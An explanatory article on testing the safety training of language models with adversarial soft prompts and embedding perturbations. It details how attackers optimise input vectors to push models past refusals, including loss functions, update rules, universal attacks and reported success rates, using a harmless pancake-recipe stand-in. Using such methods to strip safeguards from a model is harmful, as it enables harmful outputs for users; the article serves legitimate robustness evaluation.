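# Testing the safety training of language models with adversarial soft prompts

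## Soft prompts and safety-trained models

A soft prompt is a short sequence of learned vectors (lists of numbers) that a language model receives as input in place of words. Researchers first used soft prompts as a low-compute way to adapt a model to a task, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. A safety-trained model is one that its developer has trained to refuse harmful requests while answering ordinary ones. To test this training, an evaluator trains a soft prompt to make the model produce output it would normally refuse. How easily this succeeds is evidence of how robust the safety training is.

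The attack acts directly on the numbers that a model converts text into. To understand it, readers need a rough idea of how that conversion works.

### From text to next-token probabilities

Before a model can process a sentence, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are usually words, pieces of words or single characters. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "empowers", which becomes two tokens, "em" and "powers". Every token has a fixed number in the model's vocabulary. In an illustration from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), the words "Thanks for all the" become the numbers 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224.

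These numbers are only row labels for a table $E$, the embedding matrix, which the model stores with one row of $d$ numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Token 5, for example, selects row 5. Each selected row is an embedding, the vector that the model uses to represent one token of its input. "Thanks for all the" is now a matrix with four rows and $d$ columns, and no later step goes back to the words. The model also needs to know the order of the tokens, so some models add a second vector for position here, while others encode position in later layers. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) points out that a change to the matrix can therefore steer the output while the visible text stays the same.

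The matrix then passes through a stack of layers, from 12 in small models to 96 or more in large ones. At each layer, the model computes a new vector, called an activation, for every token position. A mechanism called attention carries information only from earlier positions to later ones, so the activation at "the" comes to reflect "Thanks for all" as well. By the last layer, it mostly represents what is likely to come next. A vector placed early in the input can therefore influence the activations at every position after it.

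At the last position of the last layer, the model turns the activation $h$ into one score per vocabulary token, in many models by multiplying it with the embedding matrix again: $u = hE^{\top}$. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$P(\text{token } i) = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

Given the input "Thanks for all the", the model computes $P(\text{fish} \mid \text{Thanks for all the})$ and a probability for every other token. A sampling rule picks one token, the software appends it to the input, and the computation runs again. The model generates every reply this way, including refusals. The probability of a complete reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it.

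### Safety training and refusals

A model that has only been pretrained on internet text does not reliably follow instructions, and it reproduces the toxicity and bias of that text (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023, *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*). Developers therefore train it further. The simplest method is to fine-tune the model on harmful requests paired with refusals (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026, *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*). Other common methods include reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of reply that people prefer, and direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse replies. All of these methods adjust the weights so that, after a harmful request, the tokens of a refusal become likely and those of a helpful answer unlikely.

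*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) divides a typical refusal into a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. Kim and Kim fine-tuned several base models on the same data, changing only which of these parts the training refusals contained. With both parts present, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 2% of the harmful requests in one benchmark, but also with only 39% of a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. For example, it refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. Training on rationales alone raised compliance with the harmless questions to 71%. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on the first benchmark but rose from 2% to 6% on a second. Kim and Kim conclude that stock refusal statements teach a model to react to surface wording. A soft prompt is about as unlike the training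 data as an input can be, so if refusals depend partly on surface cues, a soft prompt might well fail to trigger them.

A model can also respond safely without refusing. According to OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, the company trained its earlier models to either comply fully or refuse, and changed its method with GPT-5. The newer method penalises unsafe replies according to their severity and rewards safe replies for being helpful, so a model may answer a borderline question in general terms and leave out the risky details. An evaluator testing such a model therefore cannot count every reply without an apology as a failure.

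Refusals also leave a trace in the activations. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports an experiment with one vector, the difference between two average activations. Removing that vector's direction from the activations at all layers and positions made chat models far less likely to refuse 100 harmful instructions, and adding the vector made them refuse harmless ones. Later work complicates this account, as the title of *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) indicates. For an attack, the exact number of directions matters less than the fact that refusal depends on activations, which in turn depend on the input vectors.

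### Prompt tuning

The standard way to train input vectors comes from work unrelated to safety. In 2021, adapting a large model to a task usually meant fine-tuning all its weights and storing a separate copy for each task. Writing instructions in the prompt avoided both steps but worked less well. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) proposed keeping the model's weights fixed and training only a few extra input vectors.

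Suppose the task is to label film reviews. The embedded review is a matrix $X_e$ with $n$ rows, and the soft prompt is a matrix $P_e$ with $p$ rows of the same width. The model receives the two joined together, $[P_e; X_e]$, and training adjusts $P_e$ to maximise

$$\Pr_{\theta;\theta_P}(Y \mid [P; X])$$

where $Y$ is the correct label, $\theta$ stands for the model's frozen weights and $\theta_P$ for the numbers in the soft prompt. Lester and Constant (2022), in *Guiding Frozen Language Models with Learned Soft Prompts*, give the procedure in plain terms. The experimenter starts with some fixed number of vectors, attaches them to the front of each embedded example and runs the model. A loss function measures how far the prediction falls from the correct label. Backpropagation then works out how each number in the input and the weights contributed to that loss, but the update touches only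 the soft prompt.

The largest model in the study has 11 billion weights, and a soft prompt of five vectors for it has only 20,480 adjustable numbers. With this model, prompt tuning matched full fine-tuning on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, and even a prompt of one vector gave strong results. Smaller models needed longer prompts and still did worse than with full fine-tuning. Lester and colleagues could not interpret most of the learned vectors by looking up the nearest real tokens, apart from some that had stayed close to the class labels they started from.

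The vectors can be trained for different purposes. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) train a soft prompt as a defence, which a platform operator can add to an application's hidden instructions to keep the model from revealing them. An attack on safety training also trains the vectors while the model stays frozen, but the training target is the opening words of a compliant answer instead of the film-review label.

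### Why vectors can be trained and words must be searched for

Every operation between the embeddings and the output probabilities is one that calculus can handle. Given a loss $\mathcal{L}$, a single backward pass through the model yields the gradient $\nabla_P \mathcal{L}$, which states for every number in the soft prompt how the loss would respond to a small change in it. Gradient descent moves all of the numbers a little way in the helpful direction,

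$$P \leftarrow P - \alpha \nabla_P \mathcal{L}$$

with $\alpha$ setting the size of the step, and repeats.

This doesn't work with words because of the table lookup. Token numbers are arbitrary labels, so there is no token 5.3, and tokens 5 and 6 may have nothing in common. The gradient at the embedding of "fish" may show that a slight move in some direction would lower the loss, but there is almost certainly no token at the place it points to. The attacker has to jump to some other token, and the gradient is reliable only for small moves. There are also too many prompts to try them all, since a 20-token prompt has $10^{100}$ possible wordings with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Lester and colleagues note that finding the best text prompt therefore takes either manual effort or "non-differentiable search", and *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to parameter-efficient fine-tuning,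 describes soft prompts as a way to turn that discrete problem into a continuous one. Search algorithms for text do exist, and the better ones use gradients to shortlist token swaps, but they still have to test the candidates by running the model.

Any text prompt is also a sequence of vectors, namely the rows of $E$ that its tokens select. Soft prompts of a given length therefore include every text prompt of that length, plus an unlimited number of inputs that no text can produce. The best soft prompt must be at least as effective as the best text prompt of the same length in the same position. However, a soft prompt's success may depend on an input that nobody could type.

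### From images to embeddings

The idea of attacking safety training through continuous inputs came from work with images. In June 2023 Carlini and colleagues tried two existing text-search attacks on Vicuna, an open chatbot, to make it produce a short toxic phrase. Even when the attacker controlled 30 tokens, the better attack succeeded at most 8% of the time. To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the attacks were weak, they used brute force on the older model GPT-2 to collect cases where a working prompt was known to exist, then ran the same attacks on those cases. The weaker attack solved 3% of them and the stronger one only 11%, so its failures on Vicuna were not evidence that the model was robust.

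Carlini and colleagues then tested models that accept images. Such a model uses a vision encoder to convert a picture into vectors like those its language model normally receives for tokens. Pixels vary almost continuously, so ordinary gradient descent works on them. Adversarial images produced the chosen toxic text in every trial on all the systems tested. A trial counted as a success if the toxic string appeared anywhere in the output, which is a low bar, but attacks using text had succeeded far less often. Since some input vectors could produce harmful output, they conjectured that a better search would also find text with the same effect.

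*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of searching for text suffixes that made Vicuna carry out 99 of 100 harmful instructions. Some of the suffixes also worked on commercial chatbots that had not been used in the search, succeeding up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but only 2.1% on Claude.

In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (October 2023), Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues used neither the image nor the search. They observed that anyone with a model's weights can optimise the embeddings directly. Their attack changed all the chosen embeddings at once and did not limit their distance from the embeddings of real tokens. Against the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, it triggered the target response for every request in a standard set of harmful instructions.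 It took 8.8 passes through the model on average and was several orders of magnitude faster than the text attacks of the time. The 100% success rate measures only whether the attack triggered an affirmative reply. In some cases the model then repeated one phrase, so not every success produced a useful harmful answer.

*Soft Prompt Threats* (2024), a longer study by the same group, attacked four open models and distinguished two uses of the method. An individual attack trains a soft prompt for one request. A universal attack trains a single soft prompt on many requests, then tests it on requests not used in training.

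These were small models from 2023, but the weakness persists in newer ones. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* (2026) reports that adding random noise to a prompt's embeddings, with no training, eventually drew unsafe responses from six common open-weight models.

### Who can run the test

Training a soft prompt requires white-box access, which means being able to read a model's weights and activations and compute gradients through it. Developers have this access to their own models, and so does anyone who downloads a model with open weights. If the model is small, the soft prompt can be trained on consumer hardware.

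Outside evaluators of a closed model have only the access its developer grants. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, contrast white-box access with black-box access, which only lets an auditor send inputs and read outputs. They also describe a workable compromise, "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any process on the model through a controlled interface but cannot copy its weights. This is enough for gradient-based attacks. They reported that, as of January 2024, publicly known external audits of the leading proprietary systems had mostly used black-box access, under which an auditor cannot train a soft prompt.

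A user of an ordinary text interface is in the same position. The provider's servers tokenize the text and look up each token in the table, so whatever the user types reaches the model as rows of $E$, and no text can produce a vector that lies between the rows. The interface also returns only text, not gradients. Training the vectors on an open model first would not help much because, as Schwinn and colleagues note, different models have different embedding spaces and the attack does not carry over directly. Image uploads are a partial exception, since a picture does put vectors into the model that match no words, but the user still has no gradients from the closed model to optimize the picture.

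Developers of closed models may still have reason to test them with soft prompts. Carlini and colleagues distinguish between adversarial testing to find out what a real attacker could do and adversarial testing to measure how a system behaves in the worst case, whether or not anyone is likely to cause it. A soft-prompt attack can serve both purposes on a model with open weights, but only the second on a model that the public reaches through text alone.

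## Setting up and training the attack

Before training the attack, an evaluator has to decide which changes it may make. Researchers call the permitted changes a perturbation set. A model may withstand every change in one perturbation set but fail immediately on a change from another, so a success rate is hard to interpret unless the evaluator also states the set.

The examples below use a harmless stand-in, a model whose developer has trained it to refuse requests for pancake recipes.

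### Added vectors or changes to the request

The embedded request is a matrix $X$ with one row $x_i$ for each of its $n$ tokens. An attack can append a soft prompt $P$ of $k$ new vectors, so that the model receives $[X; P]$. Alternatively, it can replace each existing row $x_i$ with $x_i + \delta_i$.

Schwinn and colleagues placed their vectors directly after the request, within the user's turn. They avoided shifting the request's embeddings because they thought this would overfit the attack and could make the replies worse. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) instead puts 80 learned vectors before the request, on models including Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Nemo. Because tokens cannot attend to later positions, vectors before the request can change the activations at every token in it, while vectors after it affect only the positions that follow, including the reply.

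In *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) tested whether shifting the request's embedding vectors changes its meaning. On all four models, including Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, the shifts were so small that replacing each vector with the nearest real token restored the original request word for word. Most replies also stayed on topic. When a reply counted as harmful only if two language-model judges agreed, shifting the vectors succeeded more often than appending a soft prompt on every model.

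That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of placement, though, because the shifting attack had up to four attempts at each request, each with a different target text, while the appended attack had one. After one attempt, the shifting attack had succeeded less often than the appended attack on three of the four models, by a cruder measure that counts replies without refusal phrases.

Shifts are also hard to reuse, because it is unclear how to apply a set that works on a seven-token request to a request with twelve different tokens. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, avoided this problem in a test of biology knowledge. Every question began with the same introductory sentence, so they shifted only that sentence's embeddings and could use the same shifts for all the questions.

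An evaluator who trains a shift to the request's embeddings should also try random shifts of the same size. In *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, random shifts eventually worked on every model for every prompt in JailbreakBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and the first success on a new prompt typically came within a minute. If random shifts succeed as often as the trained one in the same number of attempts, training the shift has contributed nothing.

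### How far the vectors may move

Schwinn and colleagues put no limit on the size of the perturbation, because they wanted to know the model's worst-case behaviour. Other researchers impose a norm bound. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, let each embedding in the request move anywhere within a distance $\epsilon$ of where it started:

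$$T(X) = \{\delta : \|\delta_i\|_p \le \epsilon \ \text{ for every token } i\}$$

The permitted region around each embedding is an $\epsilon$-ball. The subscript $p$ determines how distance is measured, and $p = 2$ gives ordinary straight-line distance. For example, moving an embedding from $(0.20, -0.10)$ to $(0.50, 0.30)$ changes its two numbers by 0.3 and 0.4, so it moves a distance of $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.4^2} = 0.5$. The new point is on the edge of the ball if $\epsilon = 0.5$, but outside it if $\epsilon = 0.25$. When a point lands outside, the attack usually shrinks the change until it fits, here by halving it to $(0.15, 0.20)$. An attack that does this after every training step uses projected gradient descent.

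Xhonneux and colleagues set $\epsilon$ as a fraction of the average length of each model's token embeddings, from 0.05 to 0.1. If the average length were 1.2, a fraction of 0.05 would allow each embedding to move by up to 0.06.

Absolute bounds are harder to compare. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives a limit of 6.0 for perturbations at the embedding layer and three hidden layers, and *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) gives a limit of 2.0 at four hidden layers. The first attack was not necessarily three times as strong, because strength also depends on how large the activations are in each model and whether the limit applies to each vector or to the whole matrix. If 25 vectors each move by 2.0, the matrix moves by 10.

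A bound keeps the altered request close to the original, so the reply is more likely to answer the original. It also allows finer comparisons between models. An unlimited attack may break two models equally often, but raising the bound $\epsilon$ in small steps can show that one of them starts to fail at a much lower value.

However, anyone who downloads a model can ignore the bound, so an unlimited attack is the more realistic test of a model with open weights. If the ball is so small that the nearest token never changes, as with the shifts that Li and colleagues found, it contains no other text prompt. A model could resist everything inside the ball and still fail when a user rewords the request. An unlimited soft prompt can match any text suffix of the same length, although training may not find the ones that work.

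Added vectors have no original position to measure distance from. An evaluator who wants to bound them has to choose a centre, such as the embeddings of the text used to initialise them, and report it along with $\epsilon$.

### Input layer or hidden layers

The same methods work on activations deeper in the model. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, perturbed activations to train models against the perturbations. They expected attacks at hidden layers to be useful because models represent more abstract features there than at the input. After trying different choices, they settled on perturbing four evenly spaced layers, each with its own norm bound, which typically worked better than perturbing a single layer.

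They perturbed only the token positions of the prompt, not those of the reply. Their set-up required this because the attacker optimises towards a harmful reply and the model towards a harmless one, so the two share only the prompt. An evaluator also has a reason to do this. An attack that can alter activations while the model is writing can steer each word of the reply directly, so the result would reveal little about whether the model refuses requests.

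Compute hardly matters when choosing between an attack at the embedding layer and one at a hidden layer. Che and colleagues ran norm-bounded attacks at the embedding layer and at layer 5, and each took 600 forward and 600 backward passes. A soft prompt enters the model where text does, and every layer then processes it. An attack at layer 5 replaces the activations that the earlier layers computed, and there may be no input, text or vectors, that would make those layers compute the new ones. It is therefore a good test of whether the later layers can still produce harmful output, but it gives weaker evidence about what any input could make the whole model do.

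### One request or many

Individual attacks give the best chance of finding a weakness, because each set of vectors has to work on only one request. If a model refuses 100 requests and individual attacks succeed on 97 of them, the evaluator also learns which three the model still refuses.

The danger is that the vectors end up containing the answer. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023) measured how much text an attacker can dictate word for word by controlling activations. Controlling one token's activations was enough to dictate up to about 100 tokens of output, and this number grew in proportion to the number of tokens controlled. The attacker needed between 16 and 25 bits of control over the input for every bit of output. A few vectors can therefore hold a complete answer, which a model could recite without knowing anything about the subject.

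Che and colleagues used only universal attacks because their biology test was multiple-choice, and an individual attack could have forced the model to give the correct letter. A universal attack uses one set of vectors for many questions and cannot do this, so a rise in the score is better evidence that the knowledge was in the model.

The danger is smaller when the training target contains none of the answer. If an individual attack trains only towards "Sure, here is a pancake recipe" and the model goes on to list flour, milk and eggs, the ingredients must have come from its weights. Universal attacks are still useful because they test whether one fixed input switches off refusals in general, including for requests not used in training. They also save compute, since the evaluator trains the vectors once and reuses them for every new request.

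### The loss for a target opening

The usual training loss is the cross-entropy of a target opening, a short affirmative phrase written to match the request. If the phrase consists of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_m$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(P) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ln \Pr(y_i \mid [X; P],\, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

For a single token the sum has one term. If the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.02 as the first word of its reply, the loss is $-\ln 0.02 = 3.91$. If training raises that probability to 0.60, the loss falls to $-\ln 0.60 = 0.51$.

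Most of the loss on a longer opening usually comes from its first token. Suppose the target has three tokens, starting with "Sure", with probabilities 0.02, 0.90 and 0.95. The losses are 3.91, 0.11 and 0.05, so nearly all of the total comes from "Sure". The later losses are low because the software supplies the earlier target tokens when it computes each later token's probability. After "Sure, here is a", for example, "pancake" is a natural next word, even for a model that would almost never have begun that way. A low loss on most of the tokens therefore doesn't mean the model would write the opening by itself.

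The method relies on the model continuing as it began. The loss covers only the opening of the reply, and Schwinn and colleagues gave the attack no part of the harmful answer during training, so the evaluator doesn't need any harmful text. But training can fully minimize the loss while the model still repeats itself or adds a refusal after the last target token. When Schwinn and colleagues tested a universal attack on Llama 2, a toxicity classifier flagged considerably more replies at lower losses. The loss is therefore a useful guide, but it cannot replace scoring the replies.

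### A single update

Schwinn and colleagues compared several ways of using the gradient to update the soft prompt, including ordinary gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum, and found that signed gradient descent was the most stable:

$$P \leftarrow P - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_P \mathcal{L})$$

The sign function replaces each positive number with 1 and each negative number with −1. For example, suppose a soft prompt is one vector with two numbers, $(0.20, -0.10)$, the gradient is $(0.5, -2.0)$ and the step size $\alpha$ is 0.01. The gradient's signs are $(1, -1)$, so the first number falls by 0.01 and the second rises by 0.01, giving $(0.19, -0.09)$. If the gradient is accurate over this short distance, the loss falls by $0.01 \times (0.5 + 2.0) = 0.025$. Ordinary gradient descent with the same step size would give $(0.195, -0.08)$, moving the second number four times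 as far as the first because its gradient is four times as large.

Because every number moves by exactly $\alpha$ at each step, the number of steps limits how far the attack can move, even without a norm bound. In their safety experiments, Schwinn and colleagues took 200 steps of 0.001, so no number could end up more than 0.2 from its starting value. For two models with special defences they took 2,000 steps, which raised that limit to 2.0. Two attacks described as unlimited can therefore search regions of very different sizes, so an evaluator should report the step size and the number of steps as carefully as an $\epsilon$.

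A universal attack uses the same update on an average. With $N$ training requests $X^{(1)}, \dots, X^{(N)}$, each with its own target opening $y^{(i)}$, training minimises

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\left(P;\, X^{(i)}, y^{(i)}\right)$$

Suppose a second request, for a waffle recipe, has the gradient $(-0.9, -1.0)$ at the same point. The average of the two gradients is $(-0.2, -1.5)$. Both signs are negative, so the vector moves to $(0.21, -0.09)$. The first number goes up, although the pancake request alone would have pushed it down. Averaging over many requests cancels the changes that help only one of them.

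The vectors also need starting values. Schwinn and colleagues saw no considerable effect from the choice in their early experiments and started from the embeddings of a short meaningless string. Later they noticed that starting from one repeated character often made the model repeat that character in its reply. For the two defended models, they started from an English sentence that asked for compliance, which gave better replies. An evaluator who does this should also test the sentence without any training to see how much of the success it accounts for.

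### The experiments of Schwinn and colleagues

The safety experiments exist in two versions, whose figures aren't directly comparable because they use different data and different ways of judging replies. The February 2024 version used AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions, and counted a reply as a success if it contained no phrases from a list of refusals. It tested the chat models Llama 2 and Vicuna, as well as Llama Guard and Mistral, each with seven billion weights. High success rates on the last two reveal little about safety training, because Llama Guard is a classifier for unsafe text and the Mistral model was the pretrained base version.

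Llama 2 was the hardest model to attack. The table gives the attack's success rates against it in per cent. Schwinn and colleagues generated replies at 20 points during the 200 training steps. Under "any check", a request counts as a success if the attack succeeded on it at any of those points.

| Attack and test requests | Success counted at | 1 vector | 5 vectors | 20 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
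| Individual | first affirmative response | 53.8 | 58.8 | 68.5 |
| Individual | any check | 89.4 | 96.7 | 100 |
| Universal, tested on its training requests | final step | 79.4 | 88.5 | 95.6 |
| Universal, tested on its training requests | any check | 99.6 | 98.1 | 98.3 |
| Universal, trained on 50%, tested on the other 50% | final step | 90.8 | 67.3 | 79.6 |
| Universal, trained on 50%, tested on the other 50% | any check | 99.2 | 98.8 | 98.8 |
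| Universal, trained on 25%, tested on the other 75% | final step | 89.7 | 89.0 | 66.9 |
| Universal, trained on 25%, tested on the other 75% | any check | 98.5 | 100 | 99.0 |

On one model, individual attacks with 20 vectors succeeded on 68.5% of requests when judged at the first affirmative response, meaning the first point in training at which the attack triggered the target opening. The rate rose to 100% when any success during training counted, entirely because the attack had more chances to succeed. On the other three models, attacks succeeded on at least 93% of requests at the first affirmative response.

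The universal results show that the attack also works on new requests. Even in the worst setting, with 20 vectors and a quarter of the data for training, it succeeded on two thirds of the requests it was not trained on. However, new requests from AdvBench may closely resemble the training requests. Xhonneux and colleagues point out that instructions in AdvBench and similar sets tend to be phrased as blunt commands, and that some models refuse a command but comply when the same request begins with "Could you please".

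The scoring distorts the success rates. The 100-token replies began after the target opening, which the software had already supplied, and some models will continue from such an opening without any soft prompt. Sheshadri and colleagues, using different requests and a stricter judge, found that supplying an affirmative opening alone succeeded on 27.7% of requests to Llama 2 and 48.8% of requests to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The natural control is to supply the opening without the soft prompt.

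The refusal phrases may also have caused compliant responses to be counted as refusals. Schwinn and colleagues list twelve instructions on which the attack never succeeded with Mistral, and eleven of them contain the word "illegal". Li and colleagues warn that lists of refusal phrases can misclassify responses because of that word, so Mistral may have complied with these requests too.

The version published at the end of 2024 replaced the phrase list with a trained classifier and took its requests from HarmBench, a newer benchmark. It added versions of Mistral and Llama 3 defended by circuit breaking, a form of training that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful requests. Schwinn and colleagues report that individual attacks succeeded on every request for every model tested, including these two and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. An attack on the smaller models took 1.1 to 1.4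 seconds on average. Universal attacks trained on half of the requests succeeded on 91.6% of the other half for Llama 2, 97.5% for the defended Mistral and 96.25% for the defended Llama 3. Unless the paper states otherwise, it counts an attack as successful if it succeeded at any of 20 checks.

To check whether the replies were still coherent, they measured perplexity, which is low when a language model can easily predict a text. Perplexity fell under attack for every model, which suggests the replies stayed coherent, but a reply that repeats one phrase is also highly predictable. Scores from the toxicity classifier were significantly higher under attack for Llama 2 and Mistral, but not significantly different for Vicuna.

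Li and colleagues ran the appended attack as a baseline in 2026 and got much lower success rates. Under their two judges, it succeeded on about half of the AdvBench requests for Llama 2 and on fewer than one in five for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. The newer models may be more robust, but that cannot explain the drop on Llama 2, which is the same model as before. Li and colleagues scored one final reply to each request and required both judges to agree, and each of these rules lowers the rate. The 100% results are best read as what the attack can achieve with repeated chances, not how often a single attempt produces a harmful answer.

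### Comparison with fine-tuning

Anyone who can train a soft prompt on a downloaded model can also change the model's weights, but in one comparison the soft prompt took fewer steps to become equally effective, used considerably less memory and needed no examples of harmful text. Schwinn and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 for 50 steps on 100 harmful conversations, using a memory-saving method that trains a small set of added weights. The fine-tuned model complied with 88.8% of the test requests. In the published version of their paper, a universal soft prompt matched that rate after 9 steps and reached 91.6% after 20. In the earlier version, which used different training data, the soft prompt took 30 steps to match it and reached 93.6% after 90.

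The comparison is less certain than it looks from these numbers. Both versions report 88.8% for fine-tuning, although the test requests and the judging method changed between them, and both include only one fine-tuning recipe. Che and colleagues got a different ranking when they attacked nine variants of the eight-billion-weight Llama 3. Fine-tuning was among their most effective attacks and took at most 16 steps on harmful examples. Their embedding attack had a norm bound, which may have weakened it. Neither study shows that one method is stronger in general. For testing, though, a soft prompt has the advantage of leaving the weights unchanged, so the outputs come from the model under test and not from a modified copy.

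### Choosing when to stop

In every setting with universal attacks, the final soft prompt did worse than some of the earlier ones. For Llama 2 with 5 vectors and an even split, the final prompt succeeded on 67.3% of the unseen requests, although the attack had succeeded on 98.8% of them at some point in training. The final rates are also erratic. With one vector and the same split, the final prompt succeeded on 90.8%. With 260 test requests, a gap of more than 20 points is far too large to be explained by which requests happened to land in the test half. The gap must have to do with the vectors that training happened to arrive at.

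Overfitting is the likely explanation. Once the model is nearly certain to produce the target openings for the training requests, further steps can still reduce the loss slightly, but through changes specific to those requests and that exact wording. These changes don't help with unseen requests and may worsen the text after the opening. Schwinn and colleagues noticed that training on a quarter of the data sometimes gave better results than training on half, which they attribute to the smaller number of steps. The same pattern appeared in their experiments on supposedly deleted knowledge, where larger perturbations went with less coherent text and fewer successes.

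The evaluator should save the soft prompt at intervals during training and pick one of the saved versions. The training loss is a poor basis for the choice because it can keep falling while the prompt gets worse on new requests. Picking the prompt that scores best on the test requests is even worse, because some prompts will score well by luck. Suppose 20 saved prompts all have a true success rate of 80%. On 100 test requests, each measured rate will typically be off by about 4 points, and if the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 87%. Reporting that figure would overstate the attack's success rate by about 7 points.

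Counting a request as broken if any saved prompt succeeded on it doesn't solve the problem either. If there are four requests, and the prompt from step 40 works on A and B while the prompt from step 120 works on C and D, the success rate is 100%, even though no single prompt works on more than half. This rate describes an attacker who tries all the saved prompts on each request, whereas a universal attack uses the same prompt for every request.

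The solution is to divide the requests into three parts. With the 520 instructions in AdvBench, an evaluator might train on 260, use another 60 to choose the stopping point, and run the chosen prompt once on the remaining 200. The evaluator can also use the 60 to choose the number of vectors, the step size and the starting text, which shouldn't be chosen on the test requests either. Near-duplicates should go into the same part. Several of the twelve instructions that failed on Mistral are rewordings of one another, and a random split would spread them across training and test.

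Individual attacks have no unseen requests to hold back, but the evaluator should still fix a stopping rule in advance, such as stopping at the first affirmative response or after a set number of steps. The evaluator can compare rules on a few spare requests and then apply the best one to the rest. Li and colleagues had their attack try again only if the last reply contained a refusal phrase, and they used the two language-model judges only for the final score. If the judges had also decided when to try again, the attack would have had repeated chances to produce a reply that they wrongly scored as a success.

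## Counting harmful outputs

Evaluators usually summarise an attack by its attack success rate (ASR). This is the share of test requests for which the attack produces output that a judge rates as harmful, under a stated counting rule. The judge can be a list of refusal phrases, a classifier, a language model or a person.

### The parts of the rate

Suppose there are $n$ test requests and the attack gets up to $k$ attempts at each. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give a formula for the rate. With the judge's threshold added, it becomes

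$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\max_{1 \le t \le k} J(q_i, y_{i,t}) > \tau\right]$$

where $q_i$ is a request, $y_{i,t}$ is the model's reply at attempt $t$, $J$ is the judge's score and $\tau$ is the threshold above which a reply counts as harmful. The bracket is worth 1 if any attempt passes the threshold and 0 otherwise.

For the model that refuses to give pancake recipes, three attempts at each of four requests might receive these scores:

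| Request | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pancakes | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Blueberry pancakes | 0 | 0 | 0.625 |
| Buckwheat pancakes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Potato pancakes | no score | no score | no score |

With a threshold of 0.5, the attack succeeds on two of the four requests, so the ASR for these twelve replies is 50%. The same replies give an ASR of 25% if only the first attempt counts, or if all three count but the threshold is 0.65. If the evaluator excludes the potato pancake request because the judge failed to return a score, the attack succeeds on two of three requests and the ASR rises from 50% to 67%.

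An ASR also depends on the request set. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an ASR as an estimate, with the requests standing in for a wider population of harmful requests and the judge for a definition of harm. They looked at a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests, on which the reported success rate without an attack ranged from 31% for Llama 2 to 52% for Vicuna. Some of the requests asked for help such as tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten about political activities, they found only one for which any answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy. An evaluator should therefore run every request without the attack first, and read the ones that the model answers.

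### Refusal phrases

The judge that takes the least compute searches each reply for refusal phrases such as "I cannot" and counts the reply as a success if it finds none. Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, scored the same outputs with this judge and with two safety classifiers. They attacked the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 with text suffixes, not soft prompts, but the scoring works the same way for both. For each attack method, they trained one universal suffix for 200 steps and tested it on unseen requests. They trained most of the suffixes to suppress the model's refusal direction, a vector in its activations that earlier work had linked to refusing.

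| Method | Refusal phrases | Llama Guard | HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Suffix trained towards a target opening | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Suffix against the refusal direction, one position, all layers | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Same, one layer, all positions | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Same, one layer and position, pushed below zero | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
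| Same, one layer and position, pushed to zero | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Same, all layers and positions | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Refusal direction removed from the activations | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

With no attack, 39% of the replies contained none of the listed refusal phrases, yet neither classifier flagged any of them. Llama 2 had probably refused in words that weren't on the list. The measures still disagree after subtracting this baseline from the other rows. The suffix that targeted all layers and positions scored 52 points above the baseline by refusal phrases, but only one point above it by the HarmBench classifier.

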